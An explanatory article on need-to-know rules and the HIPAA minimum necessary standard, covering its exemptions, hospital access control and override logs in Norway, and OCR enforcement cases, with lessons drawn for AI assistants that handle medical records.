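# Need-to-know disclosure rules for AI assistants: lessons from the minimum necessary standard in health privacy

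## What is a need-to-know rule, and what does US health-privacy law require?

A need-to-know rule allows someone to receive information only if their task requires it. Governments have long applied such rules to military secrets, and since 2003 US law has imposed one on hospitals and health insurers, called the "minimum necessary" standard. The same problem of deciding who should receive what information now arises with AI assistants, which carry out tasks for someone by reading data, calling tools and sending messages.

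Suppose a patient with a sore knee asks an assistant to book an appointment at an orthopaedic clinic. The assistant can open the patient's whole medical record, which covers fifteen years and includes a course of antidepressants, an HIV test and a current prescription for a blood thinner. To book the appointment, the clinic's receptionist needs only a name, a date of birth, a phone number, the insurer and a few words about the knee. But if the clinic plans to inject the knee at that first visit, someone there should probably know about the blood thinner beforehand. Even for this small job, the assistant has to choose what to look up and what to pass on, and it can look up or pass on too much or too little.

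### Origins in military secrecy and computer security

The phrase "need to know" comes from the handling of secrets. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the US atomic bomb project in the Second World War, split the work into compartments. In his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), Groves wrote that people should know everything their own job called for and nothing else. The US government later wrote the idea into its general rules on classified information. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, people may read a classified document only if they have a security clearance, they have signed a non-disclosure agreement, and an official has determined that they need that specific information for an authorised government function. A shipping analyst with the highest clearance therefore may not read a file about missiles unless the analyst's work requires it.

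Computer security has a similar rule, called "least privilege." Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder (1975) included it among the design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It says that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They gave the military need-to-know rule as an example. Their main reason was that if a program fails or an intruder takes it over, least privilege limits the damage to what the program can access. A booking program that can read only names, phone numbers and insurance details cannot leak a psychiatric history, even if someone tricks it.

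Least privilege works best where the job stays the same, because someone sets the privileges in advance and the computer enforces them without examining individual messages. A general assistant may both book appointments and check for drug interactions, so privileges broad enough for all its work will exceed what most single tasks need. A person or a system still has to judge how much access each task needs.

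### Whom HIPAA binds

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the Privacy Rule, a set of national privacy regulations, in December 2000 under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). The rule governs "protected health information", which *AI Chatbots and HIPAA* (2026), a guide by the law firm Holland & Hart, describes as identifiable information that relates to a patient's past, present or future condition, care or payment for care. This covers more than diagnoses, and would ordinarily include the fact that a named person has an appointment at an orthopaedic clinic. Information leaves the category if an expert determines that it no longer identifies anyone, or if the holder removes eighteen listed identifiers and does not know of a way to re-identify the person. A clinic can't use either method for a booking because it has to know who is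 coming.

HIPAA binds particular kinds of organisation, so its duties do not automatically apply to everyone who receives health information. It covers "covered entities", which are health plans, clearinghouses (firms that convert billing data between formats) and providers who transmit health information electronically. It also covers "business associates", the contractors that handle protected health information for a covered entity. An AI vendor whose product processes patients' records for a hospital is a business associate, and the two must sign a business associate agreement before the vendor handles any data.

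In the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the minimum necessary standard named only covered entities, not their contractors, which the Privacy Rule calls business associates. The HITECH Act, a 2009 statute on health information technology, made business associates directly liable under parts of the Privacy Rule, and HHS amended the standard in January 2013 to name them. According to HHS's commentary, reproduced on the law firm page Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a use or disclosure is not permitted if the business associate fails to follow the standard when it applies.

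Much of the law depends on three terms. A "use" is the handling of information inside the organisation that holds it, such as a nurse opening a chart. A "disclosure" passes information outside the organisation, as when the billing office sends a claim to an insurer. A "request" asks another organisation for information, as when the insurer asks for the surgeon's notes. Information can leave an organisation through software without anyone noticing. Holland & Hart points out that a doctor who pastes a patient's details into an outside vendor's chatbot may be disclosing them to that vendor, even for something as routine as a chart note.

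### The text of the standard

The minimum necessary standard appears at 45 CFR 164.502(b), in the federal health-privacy regulations. When a covered entity or business associate uses or discloses protected health information, or requests it from another such organisation, it must make "reasonable efforts" to limit that information to "the minimum necessary to accomplish the intended purpose".

"Reasonable efforts" describes a duty of care rather than a guarantee. HHS first proposed "all reasonable efforts" but dropped the "all". In 2002 it also deleted "reasonably ensure" from a companion provision, after hearing concerns that the phrase implied an absolute, strict standard. HHS's stated policy is that the standard should be consistent with professional judgement, not override it. Each organisation should rely on its own assessment of what a purpose reasonably requires, so two careful hospitals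 can set different limits for the same purpose and both comply. Commenters asked HHS to put this policy into the regulation, but it thought its commentary was clear enough.

Whether information is necessary depends on the "intended purpose". The standard contains no list of sensitive facts to withhold, so an HIV result may be essential for one purpose and excessive for another. How broadly someone states the purpose therefore matters a great deal, since "book a knee appointment" justifies far less than "coordinate this patient's care". The Privacy Rule must also permit the purpose.

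The minimum necessary is sometimes a patient's entire record. In 2002, one commenter asked HHS to presume that a request for disease management, the long-term care of chronic conditions, justifies sending the entire record. HHS accepted in its reply that payment or disease management may occasionally require a whole record, but it rejected the presumption (Bricker Graydon). An organisation that requests or releases a whole record for such purposes must document the specific justification.

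Other commenters urged HHS to exempt all payment and administrative work, or all information exchanged between covered entities, and some wanted it to drop the standard altogether. HHS kept the standard, arguing that it derives from confidentiality codes already in common use, that withholding unneeded medical information is sound practice, and that the privacy benefits outweigh the burden. Its reply did not quantify the benefits or the burden, so the case rests more on professional custom than on measurement. In practice, organisations meet the duty largely through policies that tie access to job roles and through standard protocols for routine requests.

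### The six exemptions

The standard exempts six kinds of use or disclosure. HHS explained in the 2002 commentary why it exempted treatment and patient authorisations. The other reasons below follow fairly directly from what each exemption covers.

| Exempt from the standard | Reason |
|---|---|
| Disclosures to, or requests by, a health care provider for treatment | Limits on what clinicians can learn from one another could delay or impair care |
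| Uses or disclosures to the patient | The information is the patient's own |
| Uses or disclosures under the patient's signed authorisation | The authorisation already sets the scope |
| Disclosures to HHS for enforcement | An organisation under investigation should not choose what the investigator sees |
| Uses or disclosures that another law requires | The other law determines what the organisation must hand over |
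| Uses or disclosures necessary to comply with HIPAA's own administrative rules | The standard electronic transactions already specify the data fields |

HHS added the treatment exemption in the final rule of December 2000, which also dropped a proposed exemption for information a provider sent to a health plan for an audit. A companion page of Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* lists the original proposal's exemptions, and treatment is not among them.

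Some commenters also objected to the exemption for authorisations. They wanted the minimum necessary standard to apply even where a patient had signed a form, and several worried especially about psychotherapy notes. HHS answered that an authorisation must describe the information in a specific and meaningful way, and that a patient who dislikes the request can refuse to sign or negotiate a narrower one. An authorisation also permits disclosure without requiring it, so a therapist who finds the request excessive can go back to the patient before sending anything. This answer is good where the patient has real bargaining power, but less convincing where someone signs a broad form because a life insurance policy depends on it.

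The minimum necessary standard exempts disclosures that a law requires, but not those it merely allows. HHS illustrated this with workers' compensation in Texas. State law there required a provider to hand over treatment records when the injured employee or the insurer asked for them, so the standard did not apply. The same law allowed but did not require a provider to give an insurer records to work out what payment was due. The standard did apply to that disclosure, and limited the records to those needed for that purpose.

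Electronic claims work similarly. The sender fills in every data field that a standard transaction requires, without further assessment. But the minimum necessary standard still governs whether the payer may ask for optional fields, which included several in pharmacy claims when HHS wrote in 2002.

A disclosure that is exempt from the minimum necessary standard must still meet the law's other requirements. Holland & Hart warns providers against assuming that a treatment purpose is a "safe harbor" when they use AI tools. A hospital that lets an outside vendor's AI tool process records for treatment still needs a business associate agreement with the vendor. A provider generally needs the patient's specific authorisation to disclose psychotherapy notes that a therapist keeps apart from the main record, even for treatment.

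### Treatment inside a hospital

The first exemption covers disclosures to a provider for treatment and requests by a provider for treatment. It does not mention uses, so the般 common summary that "the standard does not apply to treatment" is too broad. The omission looks deliberate, because four of the other five exemptions refer to "uses or disclosures". In 2002, commenters urged HHS to exempt treatment uses as well, but HHS made no change.

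A hospital must therefore limit what its own staff open, even when they are caring for patients. Under HHS's guidance, *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, the hospital's policies must identify who needs access to do their jobs, which types of information they need and under what conditions. A hospital may let doctors, nurses and others involved in treatment see the entire record as needed, if its policy says so explicitly and includes a justification. It does not have to review each use individually. Being a doctor does not in itself give someone a right to the chart of a patient they are not caring for. HHS's collected answers in *Minimum Necessary* confirm that access should go to members of the workforce who need it for their roles.

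Legal guides can blur the distinction between using and disclosing information for treatment. Holland & Hart's guide first says the standard applies when an organisation uses or discloses information "for purposes other than treatment", which would exempt treatment uses as well as disclosures. Its next sentence is more accurate because it mentions only disclosures for treatment.

Suppose a hospital's assistant is arranging a referral to an outside orthopaedic clinic for the patient with the sore knee. The Privacy Rule counts the referral as treatment, so the minimum necessary standard doesn't limit what the assistant sends to the clinic. The standard does limit what the assistant opens in the hospital's own files. Most patients would probably expect the reverse, with more freedom inside the hospital and more care when records leave it. HHS exempts treatment disclosures so that clinicians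 get timely information. That reason is strong for a surgeon planning an operation but much weaker for a message that only books an appointment. Anyone who borrows the standard for an assistant has to decide whether to borrow this exemption too.

### A consumer's own assistant

HIPAA usually does not bind an AI assistant that a company offers directly to patients. A patient is not a covered entity, and the company is usually not a business associate, because it works for the patient and not for a hospital or insurer. When HIPAA does not apply, the minimum necessary standard does not legally limit what the assistant looks up or sends, but other laws may, including state privacy statutes and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer-protection rules.

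The assistant can lawfully receive a patient's whole record, because patients have a right to copies of their records and the minimum necessary standard does not limit disclosures to the patient. According to *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026), HHS amendments due to take effect in January 2027 call this kind of software a "personal health application", defined as a consumer-directed app that covered entities and business associates do not manage.

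Entering patient information into the same chatbot can be lawful in one setting and unlawful in another. Holland & Hart describes a clinician who uses a chatbot at work through an enterprise account with a business associate agreement, then opens the same chatbot on a personal phone. It looks the same, but no agreement covers its use on the phone, so typing in a patient's details there can be an unlawful disclosure by the clinician's employer. A patient who types the same details into the same app breaks no rule, because patients may share their own information.

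The minimum necessary standard does not legally bind a consumer's assistant, but it is a useful model because it offers a short formula that organisations have had to apply for more than two decades. Some of it transfers directly. Holland & Hart gives the example of a provider who wants a chatbot to write one letter and gives it the patient's complete record, which is probably more than the task requires. The same reasoning applies no matter who supplies the record. Other parts fit less well, because the standard restrains an organisation that holds information about other people, whereas a personal assistant acts for the person the information is about. That person may want to tell the clinic more than it strictly needs, and an assistant that refused to share the extra information would be applying the rule against its user's wishes.

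### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, proposed a broader theory that helps explain why the same fact can be proper in one message and improper in another. She introduced it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and developed it in the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). The theory holds that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of its setting, such as a clinic, a school or a friendship. It does not equate privacy with secrecy or with control over one's data. Five parameters describe any flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes, such as in confidence, by legal compulsion or in exchange for money).

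In the knee case, the assistant is the sender, the clinic's receptionist is the recipient, and the patient is the subject. The type of information is the reason for the visit, and the transmission principle is that the clinic will use it only to arrange and provide care. This flow fits the norms of medicine. It would not fit if the assistant instead told the receptionist about the patient's history of taking antidepressants. Telling an anaesthetist preparing for surgery would fit, because some antidepressants interact with drugs that anaesthetists use. If the clinic then sold that history to an advertiser, the recipient and the transmission principle would both change, and few patients would accept the result.

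The exemptions in the minimum necessary standard look less arbitrary in these terms. Most of them apply to a particular recipient (a treating provider, the patient, HHS) or transmission principle (the patient's authorisation, a legal requirement) and lift the standard's limit on how much information is shared. Where no exemption applies, the standard limits the type and amount of information according to the purpose. HHS says it drew the standard from confidentiality codes in common use, which also fits the theory, because the theory starts from a setting's established norms.

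Contextual integrity and need-to-know can still conflict. A patient who tells a friend about a diagnosis breaks no norm, although the friend has no task that requires the information. An employer might sincerely need an applicant's medical history to predict sick leave, but most people would still think it improper for the employer to receive it. A need-to-know test starts from a given task, while contextual integrity also covers whether a recipient in that setting should be using this information for the task at all. Contextual integrity is less helpful for deciding how much to share. The norms of medicine clearly allow an orthopaedic clinic to learn about a patient's knee, but they do not determine whether the booking message should mention last year's scan. To decide that, an assistant has to work out what the clinic will do with the message.

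## How do hospitals decide who may see what?

A hospital cannot decide afresh what each task requires every time someone opens a chart. In *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian master's thesis on access to electronic patient records, Hystad (2014) reports that staff at Rikshospitalet in Oslo looked up records more than a million times in October 2010. Hospitals therefore decide most access in advance, by job, and judge only unusual cases individually. The Privacy Rule sets out a procedure for this. The best evidence on how well job-based access fits hospital work comes from Norway, where several researchers have studied access logs, which record who opened which patient's file and when.

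### The procedure in the regulation

45 CFR 164.514(d) sets out the procedure, and the eCFR publishes the current text under the title *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*. The hospital first lists which staff need access, to which categories of information, and under what conditions. It can list staff by class, and must then make reasonable efforts to keep each class within its limits.

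The regulation lets the hospital decide what goes on the list. The table below shows how a hospital might fill in four rows. The last column gives a plausible task that each row fails to cover; this column is not part of the procedure.

| Role | May open | Condition | A task the row misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing clerk | Insurance details, dates of care, diagnosis and procedure codes | The account is assigned to the clerk | An insurer disputes a claim, and the answer is in the surgeon's notes |
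| Ward nurse | The entire record | The patient is on the nurse's ward | A patient who went home yesterday phones about a dose |
| Security guard | Name and room number | The guard is directing a visitor or answering a call from a ward | A confused patient has left the building, and the guard needs a description |
| Researcher | Diagnoses, test results and dates, without names | The researcher has signed a data use agreement | A test result looks impossible, and only the original chart can settle it |

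The researcher's row comes from a separate provision on "limited data sets". A hospital may share these for research, public health or health care operations after removing names, street addresses, phone numbers and other direct identifiers. The recipient must agree to use the data only for limited purposes and not to identify or contact anyone in it. Dates of care and full ZIP codes can stay, although a hospital must remove them if it de-identifies records by taking out the eighteen listed identifiers.

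When information leaves the hospital, the procedure depends on whether the disclosure is routine. For routine disclosures, the hospital must have policies, which can be standard protocols, that limit what staff send. For knee replacement claims, it might decide once that insurers get the operation note and the X-ray report. Clerks can then send those two documents without reviewing each claim.

If an insurer instead asks for ten years of notes to check whether one knee operation was justified, the hospital must review this non-routine request individually, using criteria it has developed for the purpose. The criteria might require the reviewer to establish what the insurer is trying to decide, and then to release only the notes on that knee from the relevant years. In some situations the hospital may reasonably rely on the requester's account of what is necessary. The same division into routine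 and non-routine requests applies when the hospital requests information from another covered entity.

The division also affects which disclosures software can handle. In *How may the HIPAA Privacy Rule's minimum necessary standard apply*, a 2008 answer about networks that exchange health records, HHS said that a network can automate routine disclosures through standard protocols, business rules and standardised data. It thought complex or non-routine disclosures might not suit automation and might need individual review. HHS added that networks can also limit what they exchange for treatment, though the standard does not require it.

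As the last step, a hospital needs a specific justification for sharing any entire record. According to HHS, the hospital's policies can provide this justification in advance for certain identified purposes, and the ward nurse's row in the table would depend on such a policy. The rule therefore prevents a hospital from sending entire records out of habit, but it does little to restrain a hospital whose policy lists a broad purpose.

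Uses inside the hospital need no individual review, so the limits on what a nurse opens during a night shift depend mostly on how well the hospital has defined the nurse's staff class, the categories of information that class may see, and the conditions on that access.

### Roles in an electronic record

Most electronic record systems put these definitions into practice through role-based access control, which David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn introduced in 1992. An administrator gives permissions to a role, such as "nurse, surgical ward", and then assigns people to it. When a nurse moves to cardiology, the administrator changes the nurse's role instead of editing a long list of individual permissions.

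Hystad describes how access control works in DIPS, a record system that many Norwegian hospitals use. Each user has one or more roles, and each role carries profiles that cover particular hospital units, document types and functions. When a nurse tries to open a document, the software checks whether the nurse's profile covers the patient's unit and that type of document. In its basic form, the check relies on the nurse's job and place in the organisation and does not establish what the nurse is trying to do.

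A hospital's organisational chart can be a poor guide to which records staff need. *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, a report by Norway's national audit office (Riksrevisjonen), describes midwives at the University Hospital of North Norway who could open records at several hospital sites because all the sites belonged to the same department. The auditors tested access in four departments at each of four hospital trusts in April and May 2014. At St. Olavs Hospital, they found physiotherapists, dietitians and pharmacists in general medicine who could open psychiatric records without giving a reason. None of the four trusts systematically withdrew access when employees moved to another job in the same trust.

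Riksrevisjonen concluded that staff had more access than their work required. The health minister accepted the recommendations but pointed out that patients with several conditions now see more staff, and that many employees need information from both psychiatry and general medicine. Both points are reasonable. A pharmacist checking for drug interactions may well need to see a psychiatric prescription, but not every psychiatric record in the hospital.

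Roles can also be too narrow. Hystad cites a 2008 survey by Andresen and Aasland of 395 doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers, in which 26.5% said that lack of access had kept them from doing tasks. In a 2011 survey of 264 health workers at Oslo University Hospital, 51.9% agreed at least slightly that they could open confidential information about patients for whom they had no responsibility. The percentages can't be compared directly because they are self-reports from different groups of staff, but they suggest that Norwegian hospitals were giving staff both too little access and too much. Simply widening roles will reduce the first problem but worsen the second.

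### Emergency override

Wrongly blocking access to a hospital record can be dangerous. A doctor who cannot open an unconscious patient's chart may give a drug the patient is allergic to. Lillian Røstad, a computer scientist who studied access control in Norwegian hospitals, noted that health care systems usually allow access when in doubt, whereas other safety-critical systems, such as railway signalling and nuclear plants, usually deny it.

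Hospitals add an emergency override, often called "break the glass". *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes it as a way for clinicians to bypass normal controls in a true emergency, with mandatory justification, automatic logging and later review. In a typical system, the user tries to open a blocked record, gives a reason and gets access for a limited time. Some systems also require the user to re-enter their password or repeat the override for each part of the record.

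Many Norwegian systems have a second override for legitimate, ordinary situations that the access rules fail to cover. DIPS calls this one "green light" and the emergency one "blue light". Users pick a reason from a list for green light but have to type one for blue light. The software logs the two separately, so researchers can see how many overrides staff treated as emergencies.

### How often staff use the override

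Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, analysed access logs from a hospital record system and concluded that overrides were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. The logs were also too large to audit for misuse, and many of the reasons staff gave for overrides were uninformative.

Hystad reports figures from Røstad's analysis of eight hospitals in central Norway. In one month, staff used the ordinary override for 17% of all record openings, and Hystad gives the number of overrides as 54,096. Staff used the emergency override only 67 times. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a later review, mentions a Norwegian study in which staff opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves. The numbers are close enough that both accounts may describe the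 same logs. If so, 54,096 is probably the number of patients whose records staff opened with the override. Staff would then have used it for about half of all patients in the log, even though most openings followed the normal rules.

Two other measurements point the same way. At Rikshospitalet, a 2008 project found that overrides accounted for about 15% of all the documents that staff opened. Hystad also obtained logs from Sørlandet Hospital, a trust in southern Norway with about 6,600 users. Staff there used an override 33,577 times in August and September 2013, for the following reasons:

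| Reason recorded in the log | Times |
|---|---|
| Internal control or quality assurance | 10,031 |
| Enquiry from a clinician treating the patient | 6,733 |
| Follow-up work | 4,844 |
| Documents for public bodies, legal bodies or insurers | 4,375 |
| Enquiry from the patient | 3,091 |
| Emergency | 180 |
| All other reasons | 4,323 |

Emergencies made up about half of one percent of the overrides. Most of the rest were for office work. Secretaries averaged about 20 overrides each over the two months, while senior doctors averaged fewer than 8. Multiplying the secretaries' average by their number gives about 11,700 overrides, roughly a third of the total. Nurses were the largest group of users but did not appear among the twelve job titles with the highest averages, probably because most of a nurse's patients are on the nurse's own ward, and the software can check that. Secretaries answer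 letters and calls about patients who left weeks ago or have not yet arrived.

The reasons staff gave are not very reliable. At Rikshospitalet, a third of the people who used the override most often did not deliberately choose a reason from the list. Riksrevisjonen found that the software at all four trusts it tested accepted any word or character as a justification. Some of the 10,031 "quality assurance" entries at Sørlandet may come from staff clicking the first option that looked suitable. Some overrides may also have been snooping, which a log of stated reasons cannot rule out. But unreliable reasons do not easily explain the small number of emergencies, since staff had a separate function for them and seldom used it.

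A hospital can lower its override rate by giving everyone more access, so a low rate would not prove that its roles fit its work. Staff at Sørlandet found frequent overrides cumbersome, so the trust gave them broader normal access than it had originally wanted. An override can also expose a record to people who never asked for it. At the University Hospital of North Norway, one employee's override made the patient's record available to other staff for 24 hours.

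These studies cover a small number of Norwegian hospitals, mostly before 2015, and the software and law there differ from those in the United States. The difficulty should still be similar in any hospital, because a role describes the work someone usually does, while their need to see a record depends on the particular patient and on what has just happened. For example, a staff member may need the record of a patient discharged last month because the patient's family doctor has phoned, and software that goes by job title has no information about that call.

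### Access that follows the patient's care

Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), concluded that access should follow the process of care, which is often unpredictable. Norway had already begun moving in this direction with "decision-based access". According to *Fact sheet 14 Access control*, an employee can open a patient's record only after a decision has been made to provide care to that patient. The employee's role still determines which kinds of decisions they can make or help carry out.

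The Norwegian standard for patient records gives the example of a surgeon who orders a check-up one year after an operation. When recording the order, the surgeon specifies what information the check-up will require. A year later, a different doctor opens the record under that order and gets access to that information. This is much closer to need-to-know than a general permission for surgical doctors, because the access comes from a particular task for a particular patient. A hospital could give an AI assistant access in the same way, one ordered task at a time, but someone would still have to specify what information each task requires.

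*Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian student thesis, compared decision-based access with role-based access in two simulated scenarios. It predicted that decision-based access would probably make logs easier to audit and save staff considerable time unblocking records. Sørlandet switched to decision-based access in October 2012, so the 33,577 overrides in the table above happened under the new system. Hystad gives no count from before the switch, and the number may have been even higher then, but the change clearly did not make overrides rare.

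Hystad asked a panel of Sørlandet staff what was going wrong. The two problems they ranked highest were that the system recognised too few situations automatically and that the list of override reasons often lacked the real one. The panel agreed only weakly on the order, with a score of 0.15 on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. The complaint about missing reasons is still informative, because Sørlandet's list already included equivalents of four of the six reasons Røstad had recommended adding after studying the earlier logs.

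Part of the trouble is that a need can arise before anyone records a decision. A test result may arrive after the patient has moved to another ward, or a patient may be on a ward but not yet registered there. It is easier to judge an access afterward. In *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), Daniel Fabbri and Kristen LeFevre observe that detailed access policies are very difficult to specify and maintain in hospitals. Their method looks for an explanation of each access after it happens, such as an appointment between the doctor and the patient. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that such explanations accounted for over 94% of accesses.

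The 94% figure suggests that a hospital's data usually contains some evidence of why an employee opened a patient's record. It does not show that 94% of accesses met a need-to-know test. A knee appointment, for example, explains why an orthopaedic surgeon opened the chart, but not why the surgeon read ten years of psychiatric notes in it.

Other designs also try to narrow access within the record. *A Framework for Context Sensitive Risk-Based Access Control in Medical Information Systems* criticises predefined permissions because they ignore the patient's condition and treatment. Its system adds both to the access request, calculates a risk value and grants access only if that value is below a threshold. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) describes a system that infers what kind of emergency a patient is having and releases the smallest set of records whose labels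 are relevant to it.

For a patient with an obvious heart attack, a system that shows only the records relevant to the emergency might show the cardiac history, allergies and current medicines. This approach is riskier when a patient arrives unconscious and nobody knows why. The doctor may then need to search the whole record for a cause, and a system that had selected records for the wrong emergency could withhold the part that contained it.

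## How are violations found and punished?

The Office for Civil Rights (OCR), a branch of HHS, investigates cases in which hospital staff open records they do not need or send more information than the recipient requires. According to HHS's *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule* for 2024, OCR generally tries first to get the organisation to correct the problem. In more serious cases it negotiates a "resolution agreement", under which the organisation pays less than the penalty it could have faced and usually accepts a corrective action plan that OCR monitors for one to three years. If negotiations fail, OCR can impose a civil money penalty, which the organisation may contest at a hearing.

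The table lists five cases in which an organisation paid. In the first three, people opened records they had no work-related reason to see. St. Luke's sent information to the wrong recipient. Holy Redeemer sent the right recipient far more than the patient had requested, which seems to be the mistake an AI assistant is most likely to make.

| Organisation | What happened | Rule at issue | Paid | Corrective plan |
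|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA Health System, 2011 | Staff looked at the records of celebrities and other patients | Privacy and Security Rules | $865,500 | Approved policies, training, sanctions for offenders, an independent monitor for three years |
| Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital, 2023 | Security guards opened 419 patients' records | Security Rule duty to have adequate policies (45 CFR 164.316) | $240,000 | Risk analysis, new policies, training, two years of monitoring |
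| Gulf Coast Pain Management Consultants, 2024 | A former contractor opened the record system | Four Security Rule violations | $1,190,000 | None reported; OCR imposed a penalty |
| St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center, 2017 | Staff faxed a patient's HIV status to the patient's employer | Privacy Rule | $387,200 | Revised policies and training under a three-year plan |
| Holy Redeemer Family Medicine, 2024 | Staff sent an employer a whole record instead of one test result | General rule on uses and disclosures (45 CFR 164.502(a)) | $35,581 | Breach report, new policies, training |

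### Staff with no need for the record

The UCLA case began with complaints on behalf of two celebrity patients. HHS's *Resolution Agreement* reports that OCR then found employees had repeatedly looked at the records of many other patients between 2005 and 2008. Without those complaints, the other patients might never have found out.

The Los Angeles Times' *UCLA hospitals to pay $865,500 for breaches of celebrities' privacy* (2011) says that the hospitals repeatedly caught and fired employees for looking at the records of dozens of celebrities, including Britney Spears and Farrah Fawcett. The law firm Hunton reports that OCR still faulted UCLA for failing to train staff and to sanction employees who had improperly opened records. Both accounts can be true if UCLA fired some offenders and overlooked others.

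At Yakima, a community hospital in Washington State, 23 emergency department security guards opened patient records containing names, addresses, insurance information and some treatment notes. They used their own logins, according to Thomson Reuters' *HHS Investigation of Snooping Security Guards Results in $240,000 Settlement*. HHS (2023) said the guards had no job-related purpose for opening the records.

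This looks like a straightforward violation of the minimum necessary standard, but the agreement with HHS cites only the Security Rule's requirement to have reasonable policies and procedures. The corrective plan required new policies on several subjects, including access controls and the general rule on uses and disclosures, but did not list the minimum necessary standard. The hospital did not admit liability. The parties signed the agreement more than five years after the hospital reported the breach in February 2018.

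Gulf Coast, a pain management practice, paid the largest sum in the table. A former contractor got into its record system three times, affecting about 34,310 people. OCR found that the practice had no procedures for ending former workers' access or regularly reviewing system activity. As at Yakima, the violations concerned missing safeguards. OCR can probably show that a procedure is missing more easily than it can show which fields of a record a particular job requires.

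Cases of snooping by individuals often end without a payment. In one case that HHS published, a nurse practitioner opened her ex-husband's medical records. The health system ended her access to its electronic records, reported her to the licensing authority and gave her more training. In another, a supervisor read and disclosed an employee's medical record, and the clinic responded with a reprimand and training. OCR can also refer cases to the Department of Justice when someone knowingly obtains or discloses health information illegally, and it had made 2,419 such referrals by October 2024.

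### Information sent to the wrong recipient

The patient in the St. Luke's case had asked a clinic that treats people with HIV and other chronic diseases to send information to a post office box, but a staff member faxed it to the patient's employer. According to the law firm AGG's *$387,200 Fine from HHS OCR for the Improper Disclosure of PHI*, the fax covered HIV status, sexually transmitted disease, medications, a mental health diagnosis and physical abuse. About nine months earlier, staff had faxed another patient's information to an office where that patient volunteered.

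Trimming the fax would have reduced the harm, but the employer should not have received any of it. Checking the recipient's address would have prevented this error and is much simpler than deciding what each recipient needs.

A similar mistake had milder consequences for a doctor's office in the HHS examples. The office meant to fax records to a patient's new health care provider but sent them to the patient's workplace, revealing the patient's HIV status. The employee received a written warning, the employee and the doctor apologised, and OCR required a clearer fax cover page. HHS does not mention a payment in the example. St. Luke's may have been treated more severely partly because it had misdirected a fax before.

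Someone entitled to information can also pass it to the wrong person. One hospital emailed its operating room schedule to employees, and one of them shared it with the supervisor of a colleague who was about to have surgery. The supervisor was not treating the colleague and had no other permitted purpose for the information. The hospital disciplined the employee, reviewed who received the schedule and restricted it to people with "a need to know".

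### Too much information for a real purpose

The patient in the Holy Redeemer case had asked staff to send a prospective employer one test result, unrelated to her reproductive health. They sent her full medical record, including her surgical, gynaecological and obstetric history. Staff had a real task and sent the record to the correct recipient, but nearly all the information was unnecessary.

Even here, OCR relied on a different rule. According to The HIPAA Journal, a trade publication, OCR cited the general rule that an organisation may disclose health information only as the Privacy Rule permits. The patient's request covered one result, and nothing else in the Privacy Rule permitted the hospital to send the rest. OCR did not have to decide what the employer needed to know, because the patient had already said what the hospital could send. The case would have been harder if she had written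 "send whatever the employer needs".

A health insurer in the HHS examples sent a member's entire record to a disability insurance company. OCR found that the form the insurer had relied on was not a valid authorisation. The insurer solved the problem by adopting a new form that requires someone to specify in advance which records, or which parts of a file, it will disclose.

HHS files only two of its case examples under "Minimum Necessary", and neither mentions a payment. In the first, a hospital employee called a patient's home number, although the patient had asked the hospital to use her work number, and left a message with her daughter that detailed the patient's condition and treatment plan. The hospital then gave staff specific instructions on what a message may contain. In the second, a dental practice put red "AIDS" stickers on the outside of some records, where other patients and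 staff who did not need to know could read them. OCR required the practice to move its medical alerts inside the cover.

At least one large settlement involved the standard. Aetna, a health insurer, paid $1,000,000 in 2020 to settle three breaches, according to HHS's *Resolution Agreements*. In one of them, the words "HIV medication" were visible through the windows of envelopes that Aetna had mailed to members. OCR found that Aetna had failed, among other things, to limit disclosures to the minimum necessary. Aetna had a legitimate reason to write to its members, but anyone who handled an envelope could learn something about the member's health.

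Aetna's mailing affected thousands of people, and Holy Redeemer disclosed more than was explicitly requested. An assistant's typical error would be less obvious, such as answering an insurer's question about one knee operation with ten years of notes. None of the cases above led to punishment for that kind of error. The sender could also have a defence if the insurer had asked for all ten years, since a hospital may sometimes rely on the requester's judgement of what is needed.

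OCR's other priorities suggest that such cases will remain rare. Of the 22 settlements and penalties in HHS's report for 2024, 12 followed cyberattacks or similar security incidents, and two were over data left exposed on servers. Six were over delays in giving patients copies of their records, and the other two were the Gulf Coast and Holy Redeemer cases. The six organisations that delayed records paid $645,200 in total, about 18 times what Holy Redeemer paid for sending too much. A hospital that cares mainly about avoiding penalties would therefore put more effort into giving patients their records promptly than into trimming what it sends to insurers.

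HHS's list of settlements and penalties shows a similar pattern for 2025. Of the 19 entries from January to August, 12 have titles that mention ransomware, phishing, hacking or cybersecurity, and two concern patients' access to their records. The list goes back to 2008, and no title in it mentions AI. Titles give little detail about a case, but nothing in the list suggests that OCR had begun fining organisations for AI tools that read too much.

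### How often people complain of excess disclosure

HHS reports that OCR received more than 374,000 complaints between April 2003 and October 2024. Using or disclosing more than the minimum necessary was the fifth most common allegation, after impermissible uses and disclosures, poor safeguards, lack of patient access and weak administrative safeguards for electronic records, in that order. HHS does not give the number of complaints for each issue.

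The minimum necessary standard seems to have become a less prominent issue in investigations. In May 2014, HHS ranked it fourth among the issues OCR had investigated most since 2003. HHS's annual *Top Five Issues in Investigated Cases Closed with Corrective Action* did not list it in 2016 or 2017, and a later version covering 2018 to 2021 includes it only in 2019, in fifth place.

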